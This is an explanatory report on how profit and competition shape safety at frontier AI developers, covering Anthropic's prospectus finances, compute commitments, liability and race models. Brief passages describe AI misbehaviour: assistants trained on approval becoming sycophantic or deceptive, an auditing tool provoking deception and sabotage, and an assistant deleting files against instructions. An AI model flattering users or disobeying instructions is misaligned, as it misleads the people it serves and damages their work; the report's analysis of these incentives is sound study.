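# Profit and Safety at the Large AI Companies

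## What AI companies sell, what it costs and what safety asks of them

A few companies, usually called frontier developers, train artificial intelligence (AI) models at or near the highest capability yet reached and sell access to them. They earn more when a strong model reaches customers early. But an unsafe model could, for instance, help a criminal break into a hospital's computers, and part of the harm would fall on people who never dealt with the company. How far the pursuit of profit leads these firms towards or away from safety has therefore become a question for economists and lawmakers as well as engineers. Much of the answer depends on ordinary business facts, especially which costs a firm can still avoid after it decides to delay a release.

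### The companies and their money

Google, Meta and Microsoft pay for AI largely with money from their other businesses. Google and Meta get most of their revenue from advertising, and Microsoft from software and cloud computing (renting out the computers in its data centres). OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, have no older business, so they depend on customers' payments for AI and on investors' money. xAI, which makes the Grok models, is a mixed case because it now belongs to SpaceX, a rocket and satellite company that itself raised a record sum from the public in June 2026. A disappointing model would reduce profits at Google or Meta, but it could threaten the ability of OpenAI or Anthropic to pay its bills.

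According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026), Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic, and Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell it computing power, resell Claude and compete with it.

Anthropic has given the most detailed public account of what a large AI company earns and owes. Before it sold shares to the public in November 2026, US law required it to publish a prospectus, which it filed on 26 October and then amended several times. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the company as a public benefit corporation whose founders keep just over half the votes on most matters. A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' interests with a stated public purpose.

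### What customers pay for

AI companies earn most of their money from the use of their models. Many business customers pay by the token, a small unit of text, code or images that a model reads or writes, while individuals can pay a fixed monthly subscription. Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026) reports that more than 11,900 customers each brought Anthropic at least $100,000 in the twelve months to the end of September 2026, and about 250 brought at least $10 million. Customers who pay by the token can cut their spending within days if a rival offers something better.

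Because their sales grow so fast, the companies like to quote a run rate, which projects a recent stretch of sales over a whole year. Anthropic multiplies the last 28 days of usage fees by 13 and adds twelve times its monthly subscription fees, according to National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1* (2026). By that method, its run rate was about $81 billion at the end of October, up $10 billion in a month, as Rzeczpospolita's *Nvidia, Microsoft i Google stawiają na Anthropica* reports. Its actual revenue over the twelve months to September was about $35 billion. A run rate is a guide to future sales only if nothing changes, which is a large assumption in this industry.

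OpenAI's figures are much less reliable. *Anthropic IPO raises $107.3 billion, surpassing SpaceX's record debut* (Mascarenhas and Lipschultz) reports that OpenAI does not plan to list before 2027, so it has not had to disclose its finances as Anthropic has. Hindustan Times (2026), relying on reports, put OpenAI's run rate at around $40 billion but gave no costs. It also did not say what date the figure was for or how it was calculated, so the figure may not be comparable with Anthropic's run rate.

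### What it costs to run the business

A developer's largest expense is compute, which covers the chips, data centres and electricity needed to train and run models. The table shows this expense alongside Anthropic's revenue and results, in billions of dollars. The operating result is revenue minus the cost of running the business. The net result also includes accounting charges.

| | Full year 2025 | January–June 2026 | July–September 2026 |
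|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 4.6 | 16.3 | 17.0 |
| Compute and infrastructure | 7.3 | 8.9 | 9.9 |
| Operating result | −8.1 | −0.7 | −0.6 |
| Net result | −42 | −80.7 | −23.3 |
| Part of the net result due to revalued notes and similar instruments | −34.3 | −72.4 | −21.9 |

The 2025 revenue and costs come from the Reuters account in Business Standard's *Anthropic's IPO filings* (2026). The third-quarter compute bill and revaluation come from subtracting the half-year totals from the nine-month totals in CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre* (2026). The 2026 figures are unaudited.

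About nine tenths of Anthropic's half-year loss of $80.7 billion was an accounting charge on its convertible notes, which are loans that the lender can swap for shares. Suppose an investor lends $100 on a note that she can exchange for ten shares worth $10 each. If the shares rise to $30, her note is worth $300, and the company must record the extra $200 as a loss even though it has paid out no money. Anthropic's valuation rose steeply in 2026, so its recorded loss did too. The earlier owners do hold a smaller portion of the company once the lenders take their shares, but the charge shows almost nothing about whether selling AI is profitable.

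The operating result is the better guide, and it has been close to zero. Anthropic made its first operating profit, $974 million, between April and June, then an operating loss of $567 million between July and September. The company's explanation, quoted in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026), is that it spent $5.0 billion on compute rented at short notice, which costs significantly more than capacity under contracts of several years, and took a $2.0 billion non-cash charge for matching employees' donations. Without the donation charge, the quarter would have shown an operating profit of about $1.4 billion. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) stresses that revenue grew by 47 per cent from the second quarter to the third, after more than doubling the quarter before.

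Serving customers is the smaller part of the compute bill. Of the $8.9 billion Anthropic spent in the first half of the year, about $2.4 billion went to running Claude for paying customers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). Most of the rest went to training, research and the company's own use of its models. So Anthropic sells each existing model for much more than it costs to serve, and spends the difference on the next one.

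Cash is not an immediate concern for Anthropic, which held about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September. On 20 November it announced that it had closed the sale of 1.127 billion shares at $83 each, or $93.5 billion, of which roughly $2 billion went to its co-founders (Anthropic, 2026). A private sale to other firms brought in a further $26 billion.

### How much compute Anthropic has promised to buy

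Published totals for Anthropic's future compute spending range from about $450 billion to about $900 billion. They differ because they include different items and are based on different versions of the prospectus.

The lowest figure, around $450 billion over seven to ten years, covers only cloud computing agreements. It comes from the Wall Street Journal's account of an October draft, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in his newsletter thezvi. In September, Reuters had reported $518 billion from an earlier confidential draft, a figure that covered cloud, computing and infrastructure obligations. *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (International Business Times UK, 2026) notes that about 80 per cent of that sum was non-cancellable or payable regardless of actual use.

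The prospectus that became public on 26 October left the total blank. MarketWatch calculated a total of up to $807 billion, and Tom's Hardware calculated roughly $800 billion. At least MarketWatch's figure combines firm commitments with spending that may never happen.

The amendment of 2 November filled the blank with $895.4 billion, which counts purchase commitments and leases signed up to 30 September and afterwards. An amendment of 10 November raised this to $900.9 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). Nearly all of it is for compute and infrastructure. The later total is the figure to use, but $213.8 billion of the earlier one depends on conditions or carries a right to terminate, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026). The total also excludes $150 billion to $175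 billion that Anthropic expects it might pay under arrangements with no fixed dollar amount, according to National Law Review's analysis.

Anthropic owes $70.7 billion of the total in the twelve months after 30 September 2026 and expects $451.6 billion, including that first year's payments, to fall due before the end of 2030. (The second figure's similarity to the Wall Street Journal's is a coincidence.) Almost all the remainder falls due between 2031 and 2045. The first year's payments are twice the revenue of the year just ended and nearly nine tenths of the October run rate. After that year, payments rise to an average of about $117 billion a year until the end of 2030. Anthropic can draw on its cash for a while, but it will need much higher sales to make the later payments.

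Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said at a conference in December 2025 that a developer has to order capacity years before it knows the demand. If it orders too little, customers go to competitors, and if it orders too much, it may not have the revenue to pay for it. He said that Anthropic plans around a growth scenario near the 10th percentile, meaning one that it expects to beat about nine times in ten. Even this cautious rule leaves the company with obligations that assume growth.

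### Why waiting is expensive

A hypothetical developer rents compute for $500 million a month under a contract it cannot cancel. Its new model would bring in $600 million a month, less $60 million in commissions to resellers, so releasing on schedule would earn it 600 − 60 − 500 = $40 million a month. If it delays release for three more months of testing at its safety team's request, it still pays rent and loses $500 million a month instead of earning $40 million, so the delay costs 3 × 540 = $1.62 billion. If it could return the machines while it waited, the delay would cost only 3 × 40 = $120 million. The fixed contract makes the same tests more than thirteen times as expensive.

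Real delays usually cost less than this. The developer keeps selling the previous model and can use idle machines for research. Anthropic says in its prospectus that demand exceeds the compute it has, so its machines would rarely be idle. Some customers will also buy three months later what they would have bought today. The cost of waiting is then what the new model would have earned minus what the old one earns on the same machines, plus whatever the firm permanently loses when customers move to a rival.

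First-mover advantage is the extra profit a firm gains by releasing before its rivals. Anthropic evidently thinks it matters. In its draft prospectus, the company says that new models drive use and revenue and that staying competitive takes a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases, according to The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*. A prospectus has to list whatever might hurt the business, so the passage is better evidence of how the company sees its market than of how many customers it would lose by releasing late.

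A developer can deploy a model publicly, by making it available to customers, or internally, by keeping it for its own use. Internal deployment has become valuable in its own right. Anthropic says that Claude wrote more than 90 per cent of the contributions to its code in September 2026. A firm that postpones a public release can still use the model internally, so it loses less by waiting. Any danger from the model's work inside the company also continues during the delay.

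### The four costs of safety

Safety investment is the money, staff, compute or time that a developer spends to make harm from a model less likely or less severe. It costs the firm in four ways.

Safety work needs researchers first of all, and people who can find out how a model misbehaves could often be improving the next model instead. The draft prospectus says that safety research competes with model development for skilled staff, money and compute.

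Compute is the second cost, and scarcity makes it more expensive than its rental price suggests. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic earned nearly seven dollars in revenue for each dollar it spent on compute to serve customers. If safety tests displaced paying customers, the lost sales could be several times the cost of the compute. Tests that displace other research cost less today, but they may delay the next product.

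A developer also gives up revenue when it refuses a sale. Anthropic declined to remove certain limits on the US Department of Defense's use of Claude, citing concerns about mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. This led to a dispute with the department, a very large customer.

Delay is the fourth cost, and it can come before or after a release. In June 2026 Anthropic suspended access to two of its strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for several weeks. It restored access in early July with reworked safeguards. Whatever the reason for the suspension, Anthropic could not sell those models while it lasted.

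If a company published a safety budget, only the first two costs would appear in it. The draft prospectus gave no figure for spending on safety research. Refused sales and lost weeks don't appear in any budget, so the size of a firm's safety department doesn't reliably show how much the firm has given up for safety.

The developer bears all four costs, while much of the benefit goes to other people. Economists call a harm or benefit to people outside a transaction an externality, such as smoke from a factory. For example, a test might cost a developer $50 million and prevent $200 million of expected damage, of which the firm would have borne $30 million through lawsuits and lost customers. Running the test would leave society $150 million better off overall, but the firm would lose $20 million.

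## When a single firm's profit favours safety and when it does not

A firm that would bear only $30 million of a $200 million harm may skip a test worth running. Making the firm pay for all the harm it causes can remedy this, but it can also make the firm too cautious about when to release a product, because the firm keeps only part of the good the product does. Customers usually gain more from a product than they pay for it, a difference economists call consumer surplus. An AI assistant that saves a lawyer $500 of work and costs her $20 gives her a surplus of $480.

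*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) works out what share of the harm a firm should bear. It starts with a monopolist to leave out the effects of competition.

### The right share of the harm

The monopolist has a new model that may be unsafe and two periods in which to sell it. If it releases a safe model immediately, it earns a profit in both periods. If it releases an unsafe model immediately, the model causes a disaster in the first period and the firm withdraws it. The firm can instead spend the first period testing and release the model in the second unless the test finds a fault. The test never finds a fault in a safe model, but it misses some unsafe ones.

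Let p be the chance that the model is unsafe and m the chance that the test misses the fault. A safe model brings the firm a profit of B in each period and its customers a surplus of S. An unsafe one does total harm D, of which the firm pays L. If both periods count equally, the firm can expect:

- 2(1 − p)B − pL from releasing at once
- (1 − p)B − pmL from testing first

Society's gains have the same form, with B + S in place of B and D in place of L. Suppose the firm bears the same share of the harm as it keeps of the benefit, so that D/L = (B + S)/B. Each of society's figures is then the firm's figure multiplied by this ratio, so the choice that is best for the firm is also best for society. Subtracting one from each side gives (D − L)/L = S/B, which is how Choi and colleagues explain their result: the external harm divided by the firm's liability must equal consumer surplus divided by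 profit.

If profit is $10 billion a period and consumer surplus is $20 billion, the firm keeps one third of the benefit and should bear one third of the harm. The table shows the expected gains, in billions of dollars, if it bears more or less. The figures assume a 20 per cent chance that the model is unsafe, a harm of $300 billion if it is, and a test that catches four faults in five.

| | Loss if unsafe | Release at once | Test first | Best choice |
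|---|---|---|---|---|
| Society | 300 | −12 | 12 | Test first |
| Firm that pays a tenth | 30 | 10 | 6.8 | Release at once |
| Firm that pays a third | 100 | −4 | 4 | Test first |
| Firm that pays everything | 300 | −44 | −4 | Never release |

The firm that pays for a tenth of the harm releases the model at once, although society would be $24 billion better off if the firm tested it first. The firm would keep skipping the test until the chance of a fault reached about 29 per cent, whereas testing is better for society at anything above 11 per cent. The firm that pays for all the harm never sells the model, so society loses the $12 billion that testing and then selling it would have brought. A developer that gave away medical advice could end up in this position, because it would earn little from the many people it helped, while the few it harmed might sue.

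This result covers only the release date. Choi and colleagues leave out spending on safety, for which a one-third share of the harm is too small. A safety programme that costs $5 billion and prevents $12 billion of expected harm is worth having, but a firm that bears a third of the harm would save only $4 billion and turn it down. Unless customers pay more for the safer model, the firm will spend the right amount only if it bears all the harm, and then it may release too late or not at all. So no single level of liability corrects both decisions. Choi and colleagues also assume that withdrawing a model ends the harm, which would not be true if thieves had already copied it. When they add a second firm, they find that competition can make firms release too early even with liability at the right level.

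### When the harm is larger than the firm

A firm cannot lose more than it is worth, so a firm worth $1 trillion that causes a $20 trillion harm can bear at most 5 per cent of the harm. If that firm keeps a third of the benefit from its models, it ought to bear a third of the harm, or about $6.7 trillion. Its share of the harm can match its share of the benefit only for harms up to $3 trillion, since a third of that is the firm's entire value.

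If a catastrophe would bankrupt a firm, the firm has some financial reason to prevent it but almost none to limit its size. If a $20 trillion disaster has a 1 per cent chance of happening, halving that chance is worth $100 billion to society and $5 billion to the firm. Halving the size of the disaster is also worth $100 billion to society, but nothing to the shareholders, who lose everything either way.

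The owners and managers might suffer personally in a disaster that large, and that prospect may restrain them more than the firm's possible financial losses do. But each of them would bear only one person's share of the harm.

### The case that safety sells

An accident can cost a firm money through lawsuits and through lost customers, who can leave long before a judge reaches a verdict. By this argument, a developer that wants to sell reliable products and protect its reputation already has good reason to invest in safety. Anthropic also hopes for a "race to the top", in which a developer with safer practices puts pressure on its rivals to match them.

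Much safety work has also made models easier to sell. Alignment is the work of getting a model to do what its developers and users intend. After its first round of training, a model only continues whatever text it receives, and further training on human judgements helps turn it into an assistant that answers questions. A developer that cared only about sales would still have wanted most of this further training. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes it as an effective way for models to learn beneficial behaviour.

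Rinehart (2026) argues in *AI Has Been A Race to the Bottom, Towards Alignment* that the pressure to release new models has rewarded firms for building better alignment tools. His main example is Petri, an automated auditor that takes a model through realistic conversations and tries to provoke deception, sabotage or other bad behaviour. A second model scores the results. According to Rinehart, models became substantially better aligned by this measure during 2025, with progress at Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. A score gives engineers something definite to improve, which makes safety work easier to fit into a commercial schedule.

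The scores are evidence that firms can improve alignment while they compete for customers. They don't show that customers' money caused the improvement, because a developer might do the same work out of conviction or fear of regulators. xAI was an exception to the trend, and it kept selling its models. Rinehart himself warns that the trend may not continue as models become much more capable.

### Firms that build on someone else's model

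Many of a developer's customers are businesses that build products on its model, and an unsafe model can embarrass them in front of their own customers. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) analyses a market in which several competing application firms rent a model from one provider. The firms might be travel agencies that run chatbots on it. When a chatbot gives a traveller bad legal advice about a cancelled booking, the agency loses some of its reputation or pays a fine. Safety training makes such accidents rarer, with diminishing returns.

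The provider first decides how much safety training to pay for, then bargains with each agency over the fee. The agencies then add their own safety training and compete for travellers.

Tsoy finds that the agencies generally invest more in safety than would be best for the profits of the whole industry, provider included. An agency with fewer accidents has lower costs and can sell more, but some of its new customers come from other agencies and so are not a gain to the industry. For example, Tsoy's formulas imply that, with five agencies and a similarity of 0.5 between their services (on a scale from 0 to 1), each agency values a cut in its own accident costs at about 2.3 times what the cut is worth to the industry. The cut is worth slightly more than the agency's valuation when travellers' gains are added to the industry's. So an agency can spend more on safety than is best for the industry's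 shareholders but less than is best for shareholders and customers together. If the agencies' services were more alike, their spending could exceed both levels.

The provider, by contrast, may invest too little. Its training protects every agency at once, so a dollar it spends on training can do more good than a dollar spent by one agency. But the provider pays for the training before it bargains with the agencies over fees. If extra training costs $20 million and saves ten agencies $3 million each, the total saving is $30 million. A provider that can obtain half of this through higher fees receives $15 million, so it decides against the training. The agencies would have been willing to cover the cost together, but each one bargains alone.

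Moving some of the agencies' existing liability to the provider would not solve this. In Tsoy's model, the provider raises its fees to match, and safety investment stays the same.

These results come from algebra, without data on real firms, and they depend on the AI saving each agency only a modest amount. Tsoy also leaves out catastrophes, so the model is most useful for ordinary mistakes, where somebody in the chain of sales loses money.

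### Errors that customers see

Profit favours safety most when the customer suffers the harm and can tell what caused it. If a coding assistant deletes a company's files, the company can identify the product responsible and stop buying it. Bengio and colleagues note that malfunctions can erode trust and slow the adoption of AI, which would reduce developers' sales.

However, the safety that business customers want can be quite narrow. *Command A* (2025), Cohere's technical paper on its model for businesses, identifies two strong concerns of these customers. One is controllability, meaning that a customer can adjust the model to its own safety needs. The other is that the model should treat people consistently regardless of their demographic details. Cohere tests both whether the model answers requests it should refuse and whether it refuses requests it should answer. A business may well pay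 for a model that refuses less, and the US Department of Defense, in its dispute with Anthropic, wanted the company to remove limits.

The evidence suggests some consumer demand for trustworthy products, though trust alone does not decide what people use. Zou (2026) surveyed 1,999 American users of AI assistants in June 2026 for *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market*. Of those who ranked both Claude and ChatGPT for trust, 59 per cent put Claude higher. Yet Claude was the main assistant for 7 per cent of users and ChatGPT for 58 per cent. Many people have no experience of Claude to judge it by. Among those who had heard of it but did not use it, 41 per cent placed it among their three most trusted assistants, compared with 76 per cent of its users. Some of that difference may be because people choose products they already trust.

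Zou also asked people to choose between imaginary subscriptions with different prices and privacy terms. They cared most about keeping human reviewers out of their conversations, and their choices implied that they would pay $11.20 a month for it. People tend to spend imaginary money more freely than their own, so the real amount could be lower. More importantly, this is a price for privacy, and we can't infer from it what a buyer would pay for a model less likely to injure somebody else.

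Even a dissatisfied customer may stay, because saved conversations, preferences and files make it harder to move to another assistant, as Zou points out. But about 43 per cent of users already give different kinds of task to different assistants, and they could easily move more work away from an unreliable one.

### Flattery and compulsive use

Customers are unlikely to punish a company for a harm they enjoy. Developers train assistants partly on people's approval of their answers, and Bengio and colleagues warn that too much of this training can make a model deceptive or sycophantic, which means it flatters people or tells them what they want to hear. A man who asks whether he should put his savings into his cousin's restaurant may prefer an assistant that praises the plan. He rates the answer highly and renews his subscription, and if the restaurant fails, he will probably blame his cousin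 rather than the company.

In the monopoly condition, the developer's L for this harm is close to zero and removing the flattery might reduce B, so the firm could lose money by making the product better for the person who pays for it. The problem is smaller when an employer pays, because an employer gains more from correct answers than from flattered staff.

Whether a firm profits from compulsive use depends on how it charges. If customers pay by the token, or advertisers pay for users' attention, each extra hour of use can bring in money. Under a flat monthly subscription, extra use raises the firm's computing costs and brings in no revenue directly, though a customer with a strong habit is less likely to cancel. A firm that relies on subscriptions therefore has reason to make its assistant hard to give up, but less reason to prolong every conversation.

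Flattery also carries no label, and a user who mistakes it for good advice has no reason to look for a more honest assistant.

### Disasters that hit outsiders

A person can learn from daily use whether an assistant is reliable, but not whether the same model would help a stranger make a biological weapon. She may never learn that the developer has prevented this, so she has little reason to pay extra for that protection.

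Bengio and colleagues describe this as a market failure. Firms have less incentive to invest in safety when harm is spread across many people, appears late or is hard to trace, and many of AI's harms fall on people who are not customers. They give the example of a system that creates sexual images of people without their consent. Because the images harm the victim and not the customer who wanted them, the developer cannot count on customer complaints to reveal the problem.

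When disasters are rare, buyers also learn very little from a good reputation. If a careless developer has a 1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe each year, it has about a 90 per cent chance of a clean record after ten years. A careful developer with a 0.1 per cent annual risk has about a 99 per cent chance of the same. A buyer who compared only their records would usually see no difference.

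Profit might still help if the same work prevents both everyday errors and disasters. Customers will pay for an assistant that doesn't delete files against instructions, and the training that prevents this could also make the assistant less likely to disobey when much more is at stake. But a test of whether a model can help someone design a pathogen improves nothing that an ordinary customer would notice, so the developer has to pay for it without expecting extra sales.

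The threat of damages is also weak. Bengio and colleagues note that harm can be difficult to trace to particular design choices, and that developers, application builders and users share responsibility for it. If victims of the $20 trillion disaster had only one chance in four of proving their case against the $1 trillion firm, the firm would expect to pay $250 billion. That is 1.25 per cent of the harm, whereas a firm that keeps a third of the benefit should bear a third of the harm.

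## How a race shifts effort from safety to speed

The monopolist in the last section could test its model for a whole period without losing customers. A firm with a rival may lose customers while it tests, so it may accept a risk that it would refuse if it had no rival.

### Two firms and one prize

Suppose two firms compete for a prize of 100. If both are careful, each wins half the time, and there is a 2 per cent chance of a disaster that leaves both with nothing. A firm that goes fast while its rival is careful wins 70 per cent of the time. Each fast firm adds 10 percentage points to the risk of disaster.

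If only one firm goes fast, the risk is 12 per cent, so the fast firm can expect 0.88 × 70 = 61.6 and the careful one 0.88 × 30 = 26.4. If both go fast, the risk is 22 per cent and each can expect 0.78 × 50 = 39. The table shows what a firm can expect from each choice.

| | Rival is careful | Rival goes fast |
|---|---|---|
| Firm is careful | 49 | 26.4 |
| Firm goes fast | 61.6 | 39 |

Going fast has the higher payoff in both columns. Both firms therefore go fast and expect 39 each, although they would expect 49 each if both were careful. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

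Speed stops paying only when it is much more dangerous than this. Let a be the risk that each fast firm adds. Against a careful rival, speed pays if 70 × (0.98 − a) is more than 49, which is true when a is below 0.28. Against a fast rival, it pays if 50 × (0.98 − 2a) is more than 30 × (0.98 − a), and that also gives 0.28. So each firm would still go fast if doing so added 27 points of risk, although the chance of disaster would then be 56 per cent and each firm could expect only 22. Above 28 points, both firms are careful without anyone forcing them. (Fudenberg and Koh, in a 2026 paper with a more detailed model, also find that a high enough shared risk rules out perpetual racing.)

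The limit of 28 points depends on how much speed raises a firm's chance of winning. If the only firm to go fast wins 60 per cent of the time instead of 70, the limit falls to about 16 points. Researchers disagree about how much an early lead in AI is worth. RAND, a research organisation, contrasts the view that rivals can invest and imitate until the lead disappears with the view that the most advanced AI might let a leader stay ahead for good. If rivals can catch up, firms have less reason to take risks to gain speed.

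Firms would also gain nothing by going fast if a disaster cost each of them another 126 on top of the lost prize. The 10 percentage points of extra risk would then add 12.6 to a firm's expected loss, which is exactly what it gains from speed.

The prospect of a huge loss deters a firm only if the firm's own caution makes that loss less likely. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) analyses a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of intellectual work at least as well as people. In this race, a catastrophe hits every competitor, whoever causes it. The expected loss is therefore the same whether a firm deploys now or waits, so a larger catastrophe doesn't make any firm more willing to wait.

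### How careful the leader can afford to be

Real firms have more than two options. In *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman let each team choose how much safety to give up. Emery, Park and Trager describe this model in *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2022) before revising it. Each team has ability x and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Caution slows a team down, so its performance is x − s. The team with the best performance always wins. The winner's AI is safe with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

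In the simplest case, the teams know each other's abilities and regard a rival's victory as no better than a disaster. Suppose the leader is ahead by 0.3. If it chooses a safety level of 0.8, the runner-up will choose a level below 0.5 and win, because losing is worth nothing to it. The leader therefore has to lower its own safety to 0.3, where the runner-up could not win even with no safety at all. At that level, the chance of disaster is 70 per cent. Because the leader's safety level can't exceed its lead, a lead of 0.1 would raise the chance of disaster to 90 per cent. With a lead of 1 or more, the leader could be completely safe.

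Less hostile teams run a safer race. If the runner-up values a rival's safe success half as much as its own, the leader can choose a safety level of 0.6. The runner-up could overtake only by accepting a safety level just under 0.3, and it would gain nothing by doing so, because the leader's success at 0.6 is already worth 0.3 to it. The chance of disaster falls to 40 per cent.

The number of teams matters because the best two are usually closer in ability when there are many. What the teams know also matters. The table shows the model's average chance of disaster, in per cent, for fully hostile teams whose abilities are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 2.

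| What each team knows | Two teams | Four teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's ability, not even its own | 0 | 50 |
| Only its own ability | 33 | 60 |
| Everybody's ability | 42 | 61 |

In the top row, each of n teams wins 1/n of the time. If one team cuts its safety by 0.01, its chance of winning rises by 0.005, because abilities span two units. The cut is worth making if the team's chance of winning rises by a larger percentage than its safety falls. The two percentages are equal when safety, s, is 2/n, so each team chooses full safety in a race of two and 0.5 in a race of four. In the middle row, each team's best choice is its ability divided by the number of teams, so weaker teams choose less safety. In the bottom row, the winner's safety again equals its lead, up to a maximum of 1.

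This race becomes more dangerous when teams know each other's abilities, a result that surprised Armstrong and his co-authors. In a preliminary draft, Emery and colleagues trace it to the assumption that even a tiny lead decides the race. In their own model, the better team is more likely to win but not certain to, since luck or an unexpected discovery could help a rival. When small leads matter less, it is often safer for teams to know each other's abilities, because teams that are far apart compete less hard and only close rivals still cut corners on safety.

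Emery and colleagues also drop the assumption that only the winner's AI can cause a disaster. If the losers' systems can cause one too, the race usually becomes more dangerous, because losers tend to be weak teams that gave up more safety and because each team relies partly on the others to be careful.

### Whether more rivals make the race worse

In the 2016 model, each extra team brings its own abilities. In practice, developers also compete for the same researchers and chips, so a new firm may divide up resources without adding any. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) studies firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. A firm that shifts resources from speed to safety lowers the risk of catastrophe, but it delays AGI and is less likely to reach it first.

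They find that splitting the same total resources among more firms shifts some of those resources from safety to speed. AGI then arrives sooner and is more likely to be catastrophic. A single firm with all the resources would gain from speed only by having AGI earlier. One firm among five can also win the prize ahead of the other four, so it has more reason to spend its next dollar on speed.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also identify a critical number of firms above which the risk is so high that the expected value of reaching AGI turns from positive to negative. The firms race anyway. For example, suppose AGI is worth 100 to the winner but has a 50 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe instead, in which every firm loses 150. The winner can expect 50 − 75 = −25. Each firm would get zero if they all stayed out, but a firm that stays out while a rival runs the same risk can expect −75,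 so it would rather race.

A catastrophe would affect a firm whether or not it had joined the race, as Dziuda also explains in a summary by UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where she teaches. This could explain why some heads of AI companies warn of disaster and ask for regulation while spending billions to go faster. They could be sincere in both, although the model can't show that they are.

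More money for each firm always brings AGI closer, but its effect on safety depends on the same critical number of firms. Below that number, extra money can make AGI safer because each firm can afford more safety work alongside its work on capabilities, but above it, extra money makes AGI more dangerous.

Polborn (2025), one of the three authors, had earlier reached a nearly opposite conclusion about the number of firms. In *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, each firm decides how tightly to restrict its technology. Looser restrictions make the product more powerful, and the risk of catastrophe depends only on the firm with the loosest restrictions. A firm that is stricter than its rivals therefore loses power without making anyone safer, so all the firms end up with equally loose restrictions. The firm that values victory most determines how loose they are.

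In Polborn's model, a race is most dangerous with two firms, provided that each would lose more from a catastrophe than it would gain by winning. With N equal firms, the benefit of a slightly more powerful product is proportional to (N − 1)/N², which is 0.25 for two firms and about 0.19 for four. The benefit shrinks because a small improvement is less likely to change who wins when there are more firms.

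The two models give different results because the danger has a different source in each. In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors, firms cannot pay for both speed and safety. In Polborn's model, firms can restrict their products for free, and they hold back only because restrictions make a product weaker. A merger of two developers might therefore reduce the danger if the main problem is a shortage of safety researchers, but increase it if the main problem is firms removing limits to win customers. Both findings are theoretical, so they cannot show which problem is larger in the real industry.

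### Releasing before the test is finished

A firm can also abandon a reasonable plan to test its AI model because of what a rival might do. Choi and colleagues study this by adding a second firm to the monopoly model from the last section. Each firm can release its AI model immediately or test it for a period first. If both release immediately, they share the market and the liability. If only one does and its AI model is safe, that firm keeps more than half of the market even after the other enters.

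Suppose the market is worth $10 billion a period to the firms and an unsafe model would cost them $45 billion. The firms' models are so similar that either both are safe or both are unsafe, and the chance that both are unsafe is 20 per cent. For now, suppose the test catches every fault. An untested release would then lose the firms an average of $1 billion in the first period (0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 45 = −1), so together they would be better off testing. The table shows what each firm can expect to make over both periods, in billions of dollars, depending on how much of the market an early firm keeps.

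| Early firm keeps | Both test | Release alone | Test while rival releases | Both release | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 4.0 | 4.6 | 2.4 | 3.5 | Both release |
| 60% | 4.0 | 3.8 | 3.2 | 3.5 | Both release or both test |
| 55% | 4.0 | 3.4 | 3.6 | 3.5 | Both test |

In the first row, each firm does better by releasing early whatever the other does, as in the game for a prize of 100. In the second row, neither firm wants to release first, but each would follow if the other did. Following is cheaper than going first because two early firms share the expected loss of $1 billion. A rumour that a rival is about to release could make both abandon their tests. Choi and colleagues call this a race driven by the fear of missing out.

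Firms that use similar methods are more likely to race in this model. If the two AI models in the example were independent, each with a 20 per cent chance of being unsafe, both would be safe only 64 per cent of the time, instead of 80 per cent. An early firm would then more often have the later market to itself anyway, so it would gain less from being first.

Similarity has the opposite effect when tests are poor, because a firm can learn about its own model by watching what happens to its rival's. Suppose the test misses 15 per cent of faults, an unsafe model costs the firms $50 billion, and an early firm keeps 55 per cent of the market. If both firms released at once, each could expect $3.0 billion. But a firm that waits while its rival releases can expect $3.6 billion, because the rival's release reveals whether both models are safe. Neither wants to go first, so both wait, and each can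 expect $2.6 billion.

Competition can therefore delay a release as well as speed it up. Choi and colleagues find that, for a given first-mover advantage, firms tend to race when the chance of a fault is fairly low and to wait for each other when it is higher. When it is higher still, the firms would not release early even if they could coordinate. Choi and colleagues judge these outcomes by the firms' combined profit. But people outside the firms would bear much of the harm from an unsafe release, so they might welcome a delay that the firms regret.

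### The prize and the shared danger

A racing firm ignores part of the danger it creates, and it also wants to beat its rivals. Both push it to favor speed over safety, but they have different remedies, so it helps to know how much each contributes. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tries to separate them for the period from when AI can do the work of machine-learning engineers until it surpasses human scientists in every field.

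In Gan's model, three firms divide their compute among customers, safety research and research on stronger models. Each keeps 5 per cent for safety and decides how much of the rest to put into stronger models. A firm that puts in less moves through the stages of development more slowly. It has more time to learn about safety before the most dangerous stages, but it is also exposed to the risks of each stage for longer. With Gan's figures, the benefit of the extra learning outweighs the added risk.

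The hazard is the rate at which a catastrophe occurs at a given moment if it has not happened yet. Hazards add up over time, so 1 per cent a month for a year gives a total of 0.12, which means a chance of catastrophe of about 11 per cent. Gan defines the value of a month as the amount by which one more month of delay reduces this total. When the firms are racing, the value of a month is 8.3 per cent.

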